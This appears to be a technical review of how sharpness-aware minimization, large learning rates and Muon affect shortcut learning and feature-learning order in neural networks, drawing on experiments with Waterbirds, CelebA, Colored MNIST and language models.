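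The collapse in the top row is self-reinforcing, because smaller weights make n smaller, which makes both rates more negative. The network learns nothing, and the loss never approaches zero. For these two strengths, the theorem puts the border between collapse and learning somewhere between 0.32 and 0.60, and above 0.95 the strong feature leads from the start.

All these borders are proportional to ρ. With ρ = 0.05, a common setting, the weak feature would grow faster only while n was below 0.15, which here means starting weights below about 0.047. So the effect occurs only with small weights or a large ρ.

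The effect is also milder in this example than "minor first" suggests. If we iterate the equations from 0.8, the weak feature's coefficient is never more than about 6% larger than the strong one's. The two are equal again when both reach about 1.42, and by then the loss has fallen from 0.137 to 0.014. Each feature adds its coefficient multiplied by its strength to the output, so the strong feature supplies about two thirds of the output throughout. Gradient descent from the same start would get 76% of its output from the strong feature at a loss of 0.014, compared with 67% for SAM. Since the comparison is at equal loss, slower training can't explain the difference.

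The effect can be much larger when the feature strengths cover a wide range and the starting weights are barely large enough to avoid collapse. By Moon and colleagues' lower bound, a weak feature's coefficient then often reaches more than ten times that of the strongest feature.

### Where the path ends

Moon and colleagues also prove that two-layer SAM ends in the same direction as gradient descent on almost every linearly separable dataset. This holds for any ρ, provided the two layers start equal, the loss goes to zero and the coefficients settle into a fixed proportion. That direction gives the largest margin for a given total size of the coefficients. When the dataset has only one example, it puts all the relative weight on the strongest feature.

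In the two-feature example, the growth rates approach 2 and 4, the values for gradient descent, as n grows, and the strong coefficient outgrows the weak one without limit. The evening-out is therefore temporary under these conditions, and how much of it remains depends on when training stops. Under the logistic loss, progress becomes very slow once the network is confident, so a real training run could easily stop while the features are still fairly even.

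Moon and colleagues also analyse a variant of SAM that need not return to gradient descent's solution. It moves every weight by the same amount ρ, whatever the size of its gradient. In a two-layer network trained on one example, any feature whose weights start below ρ dies out. If the strong feature starts below ρ and the weak one above it, the network ends up relying only on the weak feature. This preference is permanent, but it comes from the starting weights, so it would discard a core feature as readily as a shortcut.

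### From one example to images

The theorems about the path cover only one training example in which every feature is correct, so they don't apply when a strong feature is sometimes wrong. "Strong" here means having a large input value, which is only a stand-in for "easy". A feature like the background in Waterbirds could be easy for other reasons, such as needing only colour and texture.

The pattern isn't limited to a single example. Moon and colleagues also saw it with 100 random points in two clusters, with finite steps and in deeper diagonal networks. It appeared with random starting weights too, although the exact order then varied between runs and one feature was skipped.

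A more realistic test used small convolutional networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images of the digits 0 to 3. Grad-CAM, an attribution method that highlights regions of an image, showed that the network trained with gradient descent relied mainly on the white strokes of the digit, while the SAM network put more emphasis on the black background. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, SAM shifted the emphasis towards whichever part was darker, which was the digit in some images and the background in others.

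Moon and colleagues treat dark pixels as minor features and take this as a match with their theory, but the match is loose. A black MNIST pixel has the value 0, and in the linear model a feature of strength 0 does not grow, so SAM would not amplify it. The MNIST runs also used ρ = 0.5, ten times the usual setting, though the SVHN runs used 0.05. On Waterbirds, where the background is the shortcut, more attention to the background would be a concern.

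### Unusual images

Moon and colleagues suggest that their result may help explain a finding in *Membership Privacy Risks of Sharpness Aware Minimization* (Kim, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023). That paper is mainly about privacy, and shows that an attacker can more easily tell which examples a network was trained on if it was trained with SAM, even though the network is more accurate on new data.

To find out why, Kim and colleagues measured how much more often networks classify a CIFAR-100 training image correctly when they have trained on it than when it was left out. A high score means the networks had to memorise the image. SAM produced fewer scores near zero and more in the middle of the range. In the tiger class, the images that SAM memorised more included close-ups of heads and pictures of tigers in water.

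This memorising was useful. Kim and colleagues sorted the test images into five groups by how heavily the networks' predictions depended on a few training images. SAM's advantage over SGD came mostly from the most dependent group, which included images of white tigers, while SGD did very slightly better on the most typical images.

A waterbird on land is also an unusual image, so if SAM learns something general from rare examples, a few bias-conflicting ones might be enough to teach it the core feature. But a bias-conflicting image, unlike an unusual tiger, contradicts what the network has learned from ordinary examples. Kim and colleagues also compared their own SAM networks with published scores for SGD networks, so other differences in training may have contributed. And they studied finished networks, so their results can't confirm that SAM learns minor features first.

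### Switching SAM on late

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training*, found that using SAM only at the start of training loses most of its benefit. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, switching between SGD and SAM at different points but keeping the starting weights, batch order and other settings the same. The result is evidence against the idea that SAM's benefit comes from learning features more evenly at the start, because early use alone should then preserve most of the benefit.

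On CIFAR-10, using SAM for only the last one to five of 200 epochs was enough for a WideResNet to nearly match the test error of a network trained with SAM throughout. Sharpness fell just as quickly. Networks that used SAM for the first 80% of training and SGD for the rest had clearly higher test error and sharper minima than networks trained with SAM throughout. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had noticed a similar effect in 2022 but did not pursue it.

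Zhou and colleagues explain this by asking at which minima each optimizer can stay. Let h be the overall curvature at a minimum, b the batch size, and γ a measure of how closely the gradient noise follows the curvature. For the two optimizers to stay put, they need

$$\text{SGD: } h^2 \le \frac{b}{\eta^2\gamma}, \qquad\qquad \text{SAM: } h^2\left(1 + \frac{\rho^2\gamma}{b}h^2\right) \le \frac{b}{\eta^2\gamma}$$

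In practice, SGD settles close to its sharpness limit. The extra factor in SAM's condition is greater than 1, so a minimum at SGD's limit is too sharp for SAM. After the switch from SGD to SAM, the weights leave that minimum exponentially fast and soon settle at a flatter point in the same valley. The analysis uses the squared loss and a simplified version of SAM, but the loss curves and sharpness measurements fit it well.

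Chang and Khanna used the same kind of stability analysis and concluded that SAM strengthens simplicity bias. Their result conflicts less with Nguyen and colleagues' than it seems to, because the two papers mean different things by "simple". In Chang and Khanna's data, the label depends on whether the first two inputs differ. They compare solutions that fit the data perfectly and are equally flat but use different numbers of inputs. A solution that uses only the two relevant inputs needs four neurons, each serving about a quarter of the examples. One that also distinguishes three irrelevant inputs needs 32. SAM favours the smaller solution because more examples share each neuron. This is a bias against irrelevant detail and memorising. The analysis doesn't compare an easy shortcut with a harder core feature.

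Their experiments only partly support even this claim. The number of directions needed to account for 90% of the variation in the network's features fell only from about 6.2 with SGD to 5.6 with SAM at the largest radius. Their measure of how much examples share curvature fell by half under SAM, although according to the theory SAM favours solutions where it is high.

The switching experiments suggest that most of SAM's gain in ordinary accuracy comes from its effect near the end of training, not from more balanced learning at the start. They don't show whether the same is true of features, because Zhou and colleagues measured test error and sharpness and used no data with a known shortcut. In Moon and colleagues' model, SAM has to start early for the weak feature to grow faster than the strong one. Gradient descent on the two-feature example takes n past 3 by the time the loss falls to about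 0.07, and if SAM takes over after that, it can only slow the growth of the strong feature's lead. A network that switched to SAM for its last few passes could therefore gain nearly all of the accuracy and flatness while missing most of the early balancing. One could test this directly by training with SAM only early, only late and throughout on data with a known shortcut, and running balanced probes at each switch.

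## Tests on datasets with known shortcuts

Barsbey and colleagues ran the most systematic tests so far, measuring unbiased accuracy across a wide range of learning rates on datasets with known shortcuts.

### The learning-rate sweeps

Two of their datasets have two classes. One is a parity task like the one Qiu and colleagues used. In the other, the network tells moons from stars, and the quadrant of the image in which the shape appears is the shortcut. In both, 10% of training examples conflict with the shortcut. Four further datasets have ten classes and build on MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 photographs:

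| Dataset | Core feature | Shortcut | Share of conflicting examples (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Shape of the digit | Its colour | 2.5% |
| Double MNIST | Left digit | Brighter right digit | 2.5% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Photograph | Digit joined to it | 10% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Object | Type of image corruption | 10% |

The researchers tested small fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer, as well as a simplified VGG-11, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and the larger Wide ResNet-101-2. Fully connected networks do badly on the two CIFAR-based datasets, so the researchers raised λ to 25% for them.

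Training used SGD with batches of 100, a constant learning rate and no penalty on the weights. It stopped when the network classified every training image correctly. Networks with small learning rates therefore got as many steps as they needed, which removes much of the advantage a large rate has when training length is fixed. Most results are averages over at least three random seeds.

Barsbey and colleagues ended each learning-rate sweep at the last rate before training diverged or test accuracy dropped by more than 25% for any seed. Their finding that accuracy rises with the learning rate therefore applies only up to a limit they chose partly based on test accuracy.

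### How far accuracy moved

These are the lowest and highest average accuracies across each sweep, for a selection of cases:

| Dataset | Network | Learning rates | Unbiased accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Fully connected | 0.01–0.75 | 55.3–85.7% |
| Colored MNIST | Fully connected | 0.001–0.5 | 72.7–76.1% |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet-18 | 0.001–0.25 | 68.3–91.5% |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet-50 | 0.001–0.1 | 55.7–86.4% |
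| Double MNIST | ResNet-18 | 0.001–0.1 | 85.4–95.6% |
| Double MNIST | ResNet-50 | 0.001–0.1 | 42.0–95.7% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Simplified VGG-11 | 0.001–0.1 | 43.6–48.5% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Fully connected | 0.001–0.01 | 35.2–35.4% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | ResNet-18 | 0.001–0.25 | 26.2–47.5% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | ResNet-50 | 0.005–0.1 | 23.3–34.4% |

With ten classes and a shortcut unrelated to the label, a network that used only the shortcut would score about 10%. The ResNet-18's accuracies of 68.3% and 91.5% on Colored MNIST mean that it got at least 65% and 91% of the conflicting images right, respectively. So even the worst of these networks used the digit's shape much of the time. At its worst, the parity network came closer to using only the shortcut, which would score 50% on that task.

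Barsbey and colleagues point out that the learning rate matters more for larger networks on Colored MNIST. Accuracy varied across learning rates by about 3 points for the fully connected network, 23 for ResNet-18 and 31 for ResNet-50. The pattern doesn't hold on MNIST-CIFAR, where accuracy varied by 11 points for ResNet-50 and 21 for ResNet-18, although the ResNet-50 sweep covered fewer learning rates. On Double MNIST, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 had nearly the same highest accuracy, so ResNet-50's very large range comes from its low accuracy at its worst learning rate.

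The "large" learning rate of 0.1 is a common starting value for training ResNets with SGD, and 0.001 is very low, so many of these results could equally be read as a warning against unusually small learning rates.

Unbiased accuracy also depends on both how much the network relies on the shortcut and how well it has learned the core feature. On CIFAR-10 with no added shortcut, accuracy also rose with the learning rate, from roughly 60% to 75%. A network that recognises photographs better will score higher on MNIST-CIFAR even if it relies on the digit just as much. Colored MNIST has less of this problem because almost any network can learn to recognise plain digits. Reporting accuracy separately for aligned and conflicting images at each learning rate would help distinguish the two effects.

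A larger learning rate had almost no effect on the fully connected network trained on MNIST-CIFAR. But the learning rates tested differed only tenfold, and a quarter of the training images conflicted with the shortcut, so there was less for a large rate to improve.

The trend appeared with Adam and PSGD as well as plain SGD. With PSGD, which rescales gradients using estimates of curvature, a ResNet-50's results on Colored MNIST ranged from 24.2% to 93.1%.

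### Batch size, momentum and SAM

Barsbey and colleagues also varied other settings of a ResNet-18 one at a time, including SAM and L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights. They used adaptive SAM, which scales the climb in each direction by the size of the weights.

| Setting varied | Colored MNIST | Double MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 72.3–92.2% | 88.1–96.4% | 24.3–47.5% |
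| Batch size | 68.4–90.3% | 85.4–96.6% | 26.0–46.2% |
| Momentum | 68.4–91.2% | 85.6–95.7% | 25.9–46.4% |
| L2 regularization | 71.7–89.7% | 86.8–97.1% | 24.2–47.1% |
| Adaptive SAM (ρ) | 68.7–91.0% | 85.7–95.8% | 26.3–34.1% |

The paper lists batch sizes from 0.01 to 0.3333, which make sense only as reciprocals of the actual sizes. The matching plots label the axis 100 and 10, so the batches probably ranged from 100 images down to three.

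Again, these are the lowest and highest values in a sweep, not a comparison of two settings with everything else equal. Small differences between rows mean little. A ResNet-18 on Colored MNIST scored 68.3% at its worst in the main experiments and 72.3% here, although both sweeps started at a learning rate of 0.001.

The runs that varied batch size, momentum and adaptive SAM probably used a fixed learning rate of about 0.001, because their lowest values are within half a point of the lowest values from the main learning-rate sweep on all three datasets. If so, the table shows how much each setting can help a network trained at a very small learning rate, but not whether SAM would still help at a good one.

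Varying momentum would then partly amount to varying the learning rate. Momentum adds a fraction m of the previous update to each new one, so steps in a consistent direction become 1/(1 − m) times as long. With m = 0.99, a learning rate of 0.001 acts like 0.1. The highest accuracies in the two sweeps are indeed close.

The batch-size result is more informative about gradient noise. Reducing the batch from 100 images to three raises η/b about 33-fold without lengthening the average step. At η = 0.001, overshooting along the average gradient would require a sharpness above 2,000, and small batches tend to keep sharpness lower. Noise is therefore a more likely explanation than step length for the rise from 68% to 90% on Colored MNIST. Other explanations remain possible, because the number of updates was not held fixed across batch sizes and 93% of batches of three contain no conflicting example.

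Adaptive SAM did about as well as the other settings on both digit datasets, but on MNIST-CIFAR its highest accuracy was 13 points below that of the learning-rate sweep. L2 regularization did nearly as well as the learning-rate sweep on all three datasets. Qiu and colleagues saw no such benefit in their parity networks, but they looked at the shortcut's weights and a probe rather than accuracy. Combining a high learning rate with L2 regularization gave the best results on all three datasets, up to 94.3% on Colored MNIST and 48.3% on MNIST-CIFAR.

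### What tuning alone can achieve on photographs

Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained Swin Transformer, a type of vision transformer, on CelebA. They used AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 40.9% to 48.2% across a thousandfold range of learning rates, so even the best network did worse on that group than random guessing between the two classes. The paper describes hair colour as the shortcut and gender as the core feature, the reverse of the usual task. This may be a slip, but it makes comparisons with other studies uncertain. For Waterbirds, the paper shows a rising curve without a numerical scale.

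Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) had already found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that ordinary settings matter a great deal. They tuned ordinary training as carefully as methods built to remove shortcuts. For each method, they tried 50 random combinations of settings such as learning rate, batch size and weight decay, and ran each five times. They then chose the combination and stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data.

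Tuned in this way, an ordinary ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet reached 85.5% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds and 79.7% in CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues' network had reached 60.0% on Waterbirds. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), a method built for this problem, gives more weight to whichever group currently has the highest loss, and reached 87.1% on Waterbirds and 86.9% on CelebA. Discarding images until all groups were the same size gave 89.1% and 85.6%. Tuning therefore nearly matched these methods on Waterbirds, but left a gap of about 6 to 7 points on CelebA.

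The learning rate affected these results more than any other setting, but larger rates were not always better. Reweighting the groups worked best with small learning rates. Both balancing methods change how often the network trains on conflicting examples, so they may change which learning rate works best.

The tuning used validation images with group labels, which practitioners often lack. When Idrissi and colleagues instead chose settings by average validation accuracy, the average worst-group accuracy of ordinary training across two image and two text datasets fell from 73.5% to 57.9%. Much of the benefit therefore came from knowing what the shortcut was and choosing settings that avoided it.

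The highest accuracies in Barsbey and colleagues' sweeps have a similar advantage, since they come from the unbiased test set. On Colored MNIST, ordinary validation images might still have been enough to choose a good learning rate. If both networks classify every aligned image correctly, accuracies of 68.3% and 91.5% on unbiased data correspond to 99.1% and 99.8% on data like the training data. This difference of about 64 images in 10,000 is large enough to notice. On CelebA, ordinary errors could easily hide a difference that small, because hair colour can be ambiguous and the classes are uneven.

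### SAM with and without balanced groups

Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift*, combined adaptive SAM with group DRO. Their method first makes SAM's climb to w̃, using all groups together. It then measures the loss L_g of each group g at that point and updates the group's weight q_g:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\gamma L_g(\tilde w)}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\gamma L_h(\tilde w)}}$$

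The constant γ controls how fast the group weights change. If one group's loss is higher than another's by 1, its weight relative to the other's grows by a factor of e^γ at each step. An ordinary descent step then uses the gradients from w̃, weighted by group. In principle, this could make up for SAM's tendency to give conflicting examples less relative weight. Unlike SAM alone, the method requires a group label for each training example.

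The table gives accuracy on the worst group. In CivilComments, a network must classify online comments as toxic or not, and the shortcut is the mention of an identity, such as a religion or gender. The Colored MNIST task differs from Barsbey and colleagues' version, so the two sets of results aren't comparable.

| Training | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
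| Ordinary | 0.0% | 63.7% | 47.8% | 56.0% |
| Adaptive SAM | 34.1% | 72.4% | 46.5% | 58.9% |
| Group DRO | 68.6% | 90.6% | 87.2% | 70.0% |
| Both | 74.2% | 91.4% | 91.0% | 71.8% |

SAM alone helped on three datasets and did slightly worse than ordinary training on CelebA. Even where it helped, it did much worse than group DRO. The CelebA result fits Springer and colleagues' finding that probes could read gender more easily from a network's features after SAM.

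Kim and colleagues took the figures for ordinary training and group DRO from an earlier paper and ran the two SAM methods themselves, so differences in tuning could account for part of the gains. SAM's advantage on Waterbirds is 8.7 points, but the ordinary network that Idrissi and colleagues carefully tuned scored 13.1 points higher than Kim and colleagues' SAM network on Waterbirds and 33.2 points higher on CelebA.

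Adding SAM to group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by between 0.8 and 5.6 points. The 0.8-point gain on Waterbirds is weak evidence that SAM helps, since Idrissi and colleagues found a standard deviation of 3.4 points between runs of group DRO on that dataset. The 3.8-point gain on CelebA is stronger evidence, because the standard deviation there was only 1.1 points.

The paper also reports a clearer null result for SAM alone. Kim and colleagues built a dataset in which the colour and shape of a digit were the core features and the position of a box was the shortcut. Box position matched the label in 95% of training images but mostly indicated the wrong class in test images. All the methods learned colour, the easier core feature, almost perfectly. The researchers then removed colour from the test images to see whether the networks had also learned to use shape.

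| Training | Shape with a misleading box | Shape alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.6% | 57.4% |
| Adaptive SAM | 34.8% | 57.1% |
| Group DRO | 57.5% | 61.4% |
| Both | 66.6% | 69.2% |

The misleading box lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 22.8 points and the SAM network's by 22.3. SAM neither reduced reliance on the box nor made the network better at using shape. This doesn't fit well with the idea that SAM helps networks learn a harder feature alongside an easy one, though a probe might have shown that the network encoded shape in features its output didn't use. Adding SAM to group DRO raised accuracy on shape alone by 7.7 points, but the combined method's results varied by about 6 points between runs. If the gain is real, SAM may help mainly when another method already counters the shortcut.

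### Attributions without a labelled shortcut

Barsbey and colleagues suspect that large learning rates improve accuracy on ordinary datasets because those datasets contain hidden shortcuts. To look for these shortcuts, they used Integrated Gradients to compare which pixels affected the outputs of networks trained with small and large learning rates.

On Double MNIST, attribution measures reliance on each digit fairly directly, because the core and shortcut digits occupy different parts of the image. In networks trained with large learning rates, more of the attribution fell on the core digit. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have no labels showing which parts of a photograph are shortcuts, so the researchers needed substitutes for those labels.

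Barsbey and colleagues chose example images that more than 75% of the networks trained with large learning rates classified correctly, but fewer than 25% of those trained with small rates did. On these images, the small-rate networks responded more to backgrounds, colours and textures, and the large-rate networks more to the outlines of objects. Because the small-rate networks mostly misclassified these images, they are likely to have responded to the wrong features, whatever the reason for their mistakes. The examples therefore illustrate how the networks differ but can't show how often small-rate networks use a shortcut.

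The researchers also used two numerical measures. The first was the entropy of the attribution map, which is high when the attribution spreads over many pixels. A CIFAR image has 1,024 pixels, so the entropy is 10 bits if the attribution is equal on all of them and 8 bits if it is equal on 256 and zero elsewhere. The entropy would be 8 bits whether those 256 pixels showed a bird or the sky behind it, so lower entropy doesn't establish that a network relies on the right features.

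For the second measure, the researchers used a separate network, DeepLabV3, to mark the background of each image, then calculated the share of attribution that fell there. This measure is more relevant to shortcut retention than the first. Both measures fell as the learning rate rose, while accuracy increased.

Using the background is sometimes reasonable. In CIFAR-10, sky makes "plane" more likely in both the training and test images. Better object recognition may also reduce how much a network relies on the background, in which case the drop in background attribution would be a result of the higher accuracy rather than its cause.

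On ImageNet, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 varied only between about 62.5% and 64%. Barsbey and colleagues again found that attributions focused more on the object at large learning rates. Replacing the backgrounds of test images, as Kirichenko and colleagues did for Waterbirds, would be a stronger test. If large learning rates reduce reliance on the background, networks trained with them should lose less accuracy when the background changes.

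### Language models

There is much less evidence for text. *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM* (Singh, Mobahi and colleagues, 2025) found that SAM usually gave a higher validation loss than AdamW when training language models from scratch, despite using more computation. "Spurious" in the title refers to lowering sharpness without making the model's function any smoother, not to shortcuts.

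Their explanation starts from an approximation in which SAM adds to the loss a penalty of ρ times the length of the gradient. Lowering that penalty can reduce sharpness either by changing how the output depends on the weights or by changing the scores so that the loss itself curves less.

The second way has an easy but unhelpful solution, which is for the model to become more confident. With two classes, the curvature of the loss is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to one of them. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%, so a more confident model can look flatter whether or not its answers are correct. In vision transformers, the two parts of the penalty's gradient were similar in size for most of training, while in language models the part that acts through the scores dominated.

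Singh and colleagues therefore proposed Functional-SAM, which uses the perturbed weights only to compute the Jacobian. Baek and colleagues' experiments with wrong labels also suggested that the Jacobian is the useful part of SAM. Functional-SAM did better than AdamW over the same number of training steps, and better still when combined with a perturbation that accounts for AdamW's rescaling. The combination's gains held as models grew to more than a billion weights, but comparing it with AdamW at equal computation would be less favourable to it.

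The result gives some reason to doubt that SAM's effects on shortcuts in image networks would carry over to language models. If SAM made a model more confident on examples where the shortcut works, it would worsen gradient starvation, whereas the climb reduced it in the worked example for LSAM. Singh and colleagues measured loss on ordinary web text and didn't test for this.

Fine-tuning may be different. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Improves Language Model Generalization* (2021) reported that fine-tuning language models with SAM gave better results at every model size. Singh and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning is a special case because the weights don't move far. But the 2021 results concern general performance, so they don't show whether the models relied less on shortcuts.

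Kim and colleagues' result on CivilComments is the closest thing to a direct test. SAM reached 58.9% there, below the 61.3% that Idrissi and colleagues got by tuning ordinary training. No one seems to have independently repeated Barsbey and colleagues' learning-rate sweeps either, on images or on text. The sentence-comparison task in which words like "never" are the shortcut would be a good candidate, because even after tuning, ordinary training reached only 67.6% on its worst group, compared with 78.0% for group DRO.

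## Why flat minima and even learning can favour the shortcut

Several studies place the shortcut in the flattest part of the loss surface, and on some data, learning features more evenly strengthens the shortcut instead of the core feature. Much of the case for noisy gradients, large learning rates and SAM therefore rests on two assumptions that can fail: that flat minima are good solutions, and that a network which learns its features evenly will rely less on the shortcut.

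### Colour in the widest valley

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on data in which several cues predicted the label equally well. One dataset consisted of simple drawings, and in training each class had its own colour, scale, shape and orientation. In the test images these cues varied independently, so a network's answers showed which one it had followed. A fully connected network and a vision transformer followed colour almost exclusively, and a ResNet clearly favoured it. On photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age.

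To find out why, the researchers compared the loss surface around networks that used different cues. Ordinary training on the original data almost never produces a network that relies on orientation, so they trained one on every combination of cues, with orientation as the label. They did the same for the other cues. They moved each network's weights in two random directions and measured the loss on the original data, where all the cues agree. The loss rose slowly around the colour network and steeply around the orientation network. For the faces, the loss also rose more slowly around the ethnicity network than around the age network, but the difference was smaller.

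They also estimated how much of the weight space is occupied by solutions that use each cue. They displaced the weights of each network by a chosen distance, retrained it for 50 epochs and checked which cue it now used. Networks that had used colour returned to colour even after large displacements, while networks that had used another cue switched to colour as the displacement grew. Along a curved path of almost zero loss from a colour network to an orientation network, the networks kept using colour until close to the orientation end.

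Their explanation is that simple functions take up more of the weight space, so training is more likely to land on one. A ResNet needed about 1,200 parameters to fit the colour labels, 4,600 for scale and 17,600 for shape, and even 273,000 weren't enough for orientation. The ResNet preferred the cues in that order. Ranking the cues by basin width put shape ahead of scale, so simplicity, width and preference correlate only roughly.

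Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, found much the same in language models that answer questions about a passage. Any of three shortcuts would answer every training question: look in the first sentence, look in the sentence most like the question, or pick the only name of the right type. BERT and RoBERTa mostly learned to look in the first sentence. On multiple-choice questions, they ended up relying more on a single word that correlated with the right answer than on word overlap with the passage. The loss surface around the preferred shortcuts looked flatter and deeper. However, the researchers compared the plots by eye, and "deeper" means that the loss was also lower, so these networks may simply have fitted the shared data better.

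Two of their other results qualify this account. The multiple-choice models followed word overlap first and only later switched to the single word, so flatness matched the cue they ended with, not the one they learned first. Also, the more readily the models learned a shortcut, the fewer conflicting examples they needed to do equally well with and without it, so a very attractive shortcut can still be fairly easy to counter.

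Two further studies found that the loss surface was flatter when the training data contained a shortcut. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, changed a single pixel in every CIFAR-10 training image, using the same position and colour for all images of a class. A ResNet-18 trained on these images classified 15.6% of clean test images correctly, compared with 94.0% for one trained on clean images, and its loss surface was much flatter. Even a network first trained on clean images ended up in one of these poor minima after fine-tuning on the altered ones. Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information*, put a white patch on every even digit in MNIST and trained a network to tell odd from even. The loss was nearly flat around the solution with the patch, but formed a valley without it.

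### Flat where nothing conflicts

If shortcut solutions are the flattest, a method that favours flat minima should converge to them rather than to other solutions that fit the data equally well. This is a serious objection to SAM when the shortcut is right on every training example, as it was in the data used for all these loss surfaces. A few training examples where the shortcut is wrong change the geometry considerably.

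Suppose a network sees only the shortcut, and let p be the probability it gives to the class that the shortcut indicates. The curvature along the shortcut direction is again proportional to p(1 − p). If no training examples conflict with the shortcut, p can get arbitrarily close to 1. At a score of 10, p(1 − p) is about 0.000045. If 10% of examples conflict, the score settles at log 9, where p is 0.9 and p(1 − p) is 0.09, about 2,000 times as large. This is consistent with Rosenfeld and Risteski's observation about the sky, where images that pulled in opposite directions increased the curvature.

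The curvature falls again once the network learns a way to fit the conflicting examples. The shortcut alone cannot fit them, so the remaining options are a solution that uses the core feature and one that uses the shortcut and memorises the exceptions. Chang and Khanna's analysis suggests that SAM disfavours memorising, but none of the four landscape studies compared these two solutions.

The measurements also have problems. Wu et al. and Adnan et al. compared a network trained on an easy problem with one trained on a harder problem. The network trained on the easy problem will usually be more confident, which by itself makes the loss look flatter. Scimeca et al. and Shinoda et al. partly avoided this problem by measuring the loss on shared data, but their networks still came from different training sets and may have weights of different sizes.

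The same function can be at a flat or a sharp minimum, depending on the weights that produce it. Suppose a network's output is the product of two weights, the target is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. Weights of 1 and 1 give the right output, and so do weights of 10 and 0.1. The sharpness is the sum of the squared weights, which is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second.

Flatness may not be why SAM works, since Springer and colleagues attribute its benefit to how it changes each update. Flatness also does not guarantee good generalisation. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments in which full-batch training with large steps reached flat solutions that did poorly on new data.

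A little evidence points the other way. Barsbey and colleagues report what they call initial evidence that the wide minima they found with large learning rates went together with more use of the core feature. They varied the learning rate, not the width itself, so the width could be a side effect of whatever made the network use the core feature. Still, the result shows that wide minima and shortcuts don't always go together.

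### Fewer active features

Another objection is to the idea that these optimizers make a network learn more features. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that SGD with large steps leads to sparser features. For each training image, they measured the share of active neurons in a layer, counting neurons whose outputs had a correlation of at least 0.95 as one. In the last block of a DenseNet, a deep image classifier, this share was typically 50–60% after training with small steps and 10–20% with larger ones. The large-step networks were also more accurate. On CIFAR-100, without the usual training refinements, their test error was 35%, compared with 60% for small steps.

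In their account, large steps make the weights bounce between the sides of a valley, which keeps the loss well above zero. Because SGD's noise grows with the loss, the noise stays strong and shrinks whatever the network doesn't need to fit the data. Chen and colleagues' noise-driven collapse is closely related. They illustrate their account with a linear model that has 200 inputs, of which 20 matter, and 80 training examples. The longer they kept the step size large, the sparser the final solution. Full-batch gradient descent with large steps did not, in general, find the sparsest solution, so large steps alone aren't enough.

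This is easier to reconcile with even learning than it sounds, because active neurons are counted separately for each image. In a layer of 100 neurons where each responds to a different tenth of the images, only 10% would be active on any one image, but all 100 would be used across the dataset. The finding that SAM gives low-rank features is based instead on the number of directions in which the features vary across the whole dataset. The layer in this example would be sparse by the first measure and close to full rank by the second, and neither measure shows which features it has learned.

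The number of features that remain therefore matters less than which ones remain. In Qiu and colleagues' parity task, the shortcut used four inputs and the core feature used ten. If the shortcut were always right, the sparsest solution would use the shortcut alone. When some examples conflict with the shortcut, the core feature alone fits every example with ten inputs. Using both features takes fourteen, and memorising the exceptions to the shortcut would probably take even more. Pressure towards sparsity would then work against the shortcut.

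That argument is idealised, since sparse neurons aren't the same as few inputs, and Qiu and colleagues' networks did keep the shortcut when 10% of examples conflicted with it.

Barsbey and colleagues offer a more direct reason to think that sparsity doesn't cause the gains. As they raised the learning rate, unbiased accuracy began to improve at rates too small to make the activations sparser. So did the ability to remove neurons without losing accuracy. They conclude that sparse activations are a downstream effect of large learning rates.

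Their figures for a ResNet-18 on MNIST-CIFAR fit this. Accuracy changed a lot across the sweep, while a score for how well a small subset of the activations approximates all of them ranged only from 0.29 to 0.34. A measure of how selectively neurons respond to one true class ranged from 0.23 to 0.37. Sparsity could still contribute at the highest learning rates, but it can't explain an improvement that appears before it does.

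### A faint pixel and a bright one

The most direct way to test even learning is to use an optimizer built to produce it. Muon is close to such an optimizer because its updates are equal-sized. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares it with SGD.

The analysis starts with a two-layer linear network in which each feature has a strength s. Gradient descent from small weights takes time proportional to 1/s to learn a feature, so a feature of strength 1 takes four times as long as one of strength 4. Under a simplified version of Muon, the learned strength of both features grows as t², where t is training time, until each reaches its full strength. The network therefore learns the two equally until t = 1, when the weak feature is fully learned. The strong feature keeps growing until it reaches 4 at t = 2.

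They then trained a small convolutional network on MNIST digits with one extra pixel lit in each image, at a position that depended on the digit. In training, either the digit or the pixel alone was enough to predict the label. For testing, they removed the pixel or moved it to the position for another digit.

With the pixel at ordinary brightness, the network trained with SGD relied on the digit alone for much of training and began to use the pixel later than the network trained with Muon. At the end of training, when the digit and the pixel disagreed, the SGD network's predictions more often matched the digit and the Muon network's more often matched the pixel. Linear probes could recover both features from the last hidden layer of either network throughout training, so the networks differed in how much they relied on each feature. Training for 100 epochs instead of ten didn't reverse the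 result for SGD.

Dragutinović and colleagues then varied the brightness of the pixel. SGD did better than Muon when the pixel was faint, and worse when it was bright. They attribute this to SGD's tendency to learn the strongest feature first, which is the digit when the pixel is faint and the shortcut pixel when it is bright.

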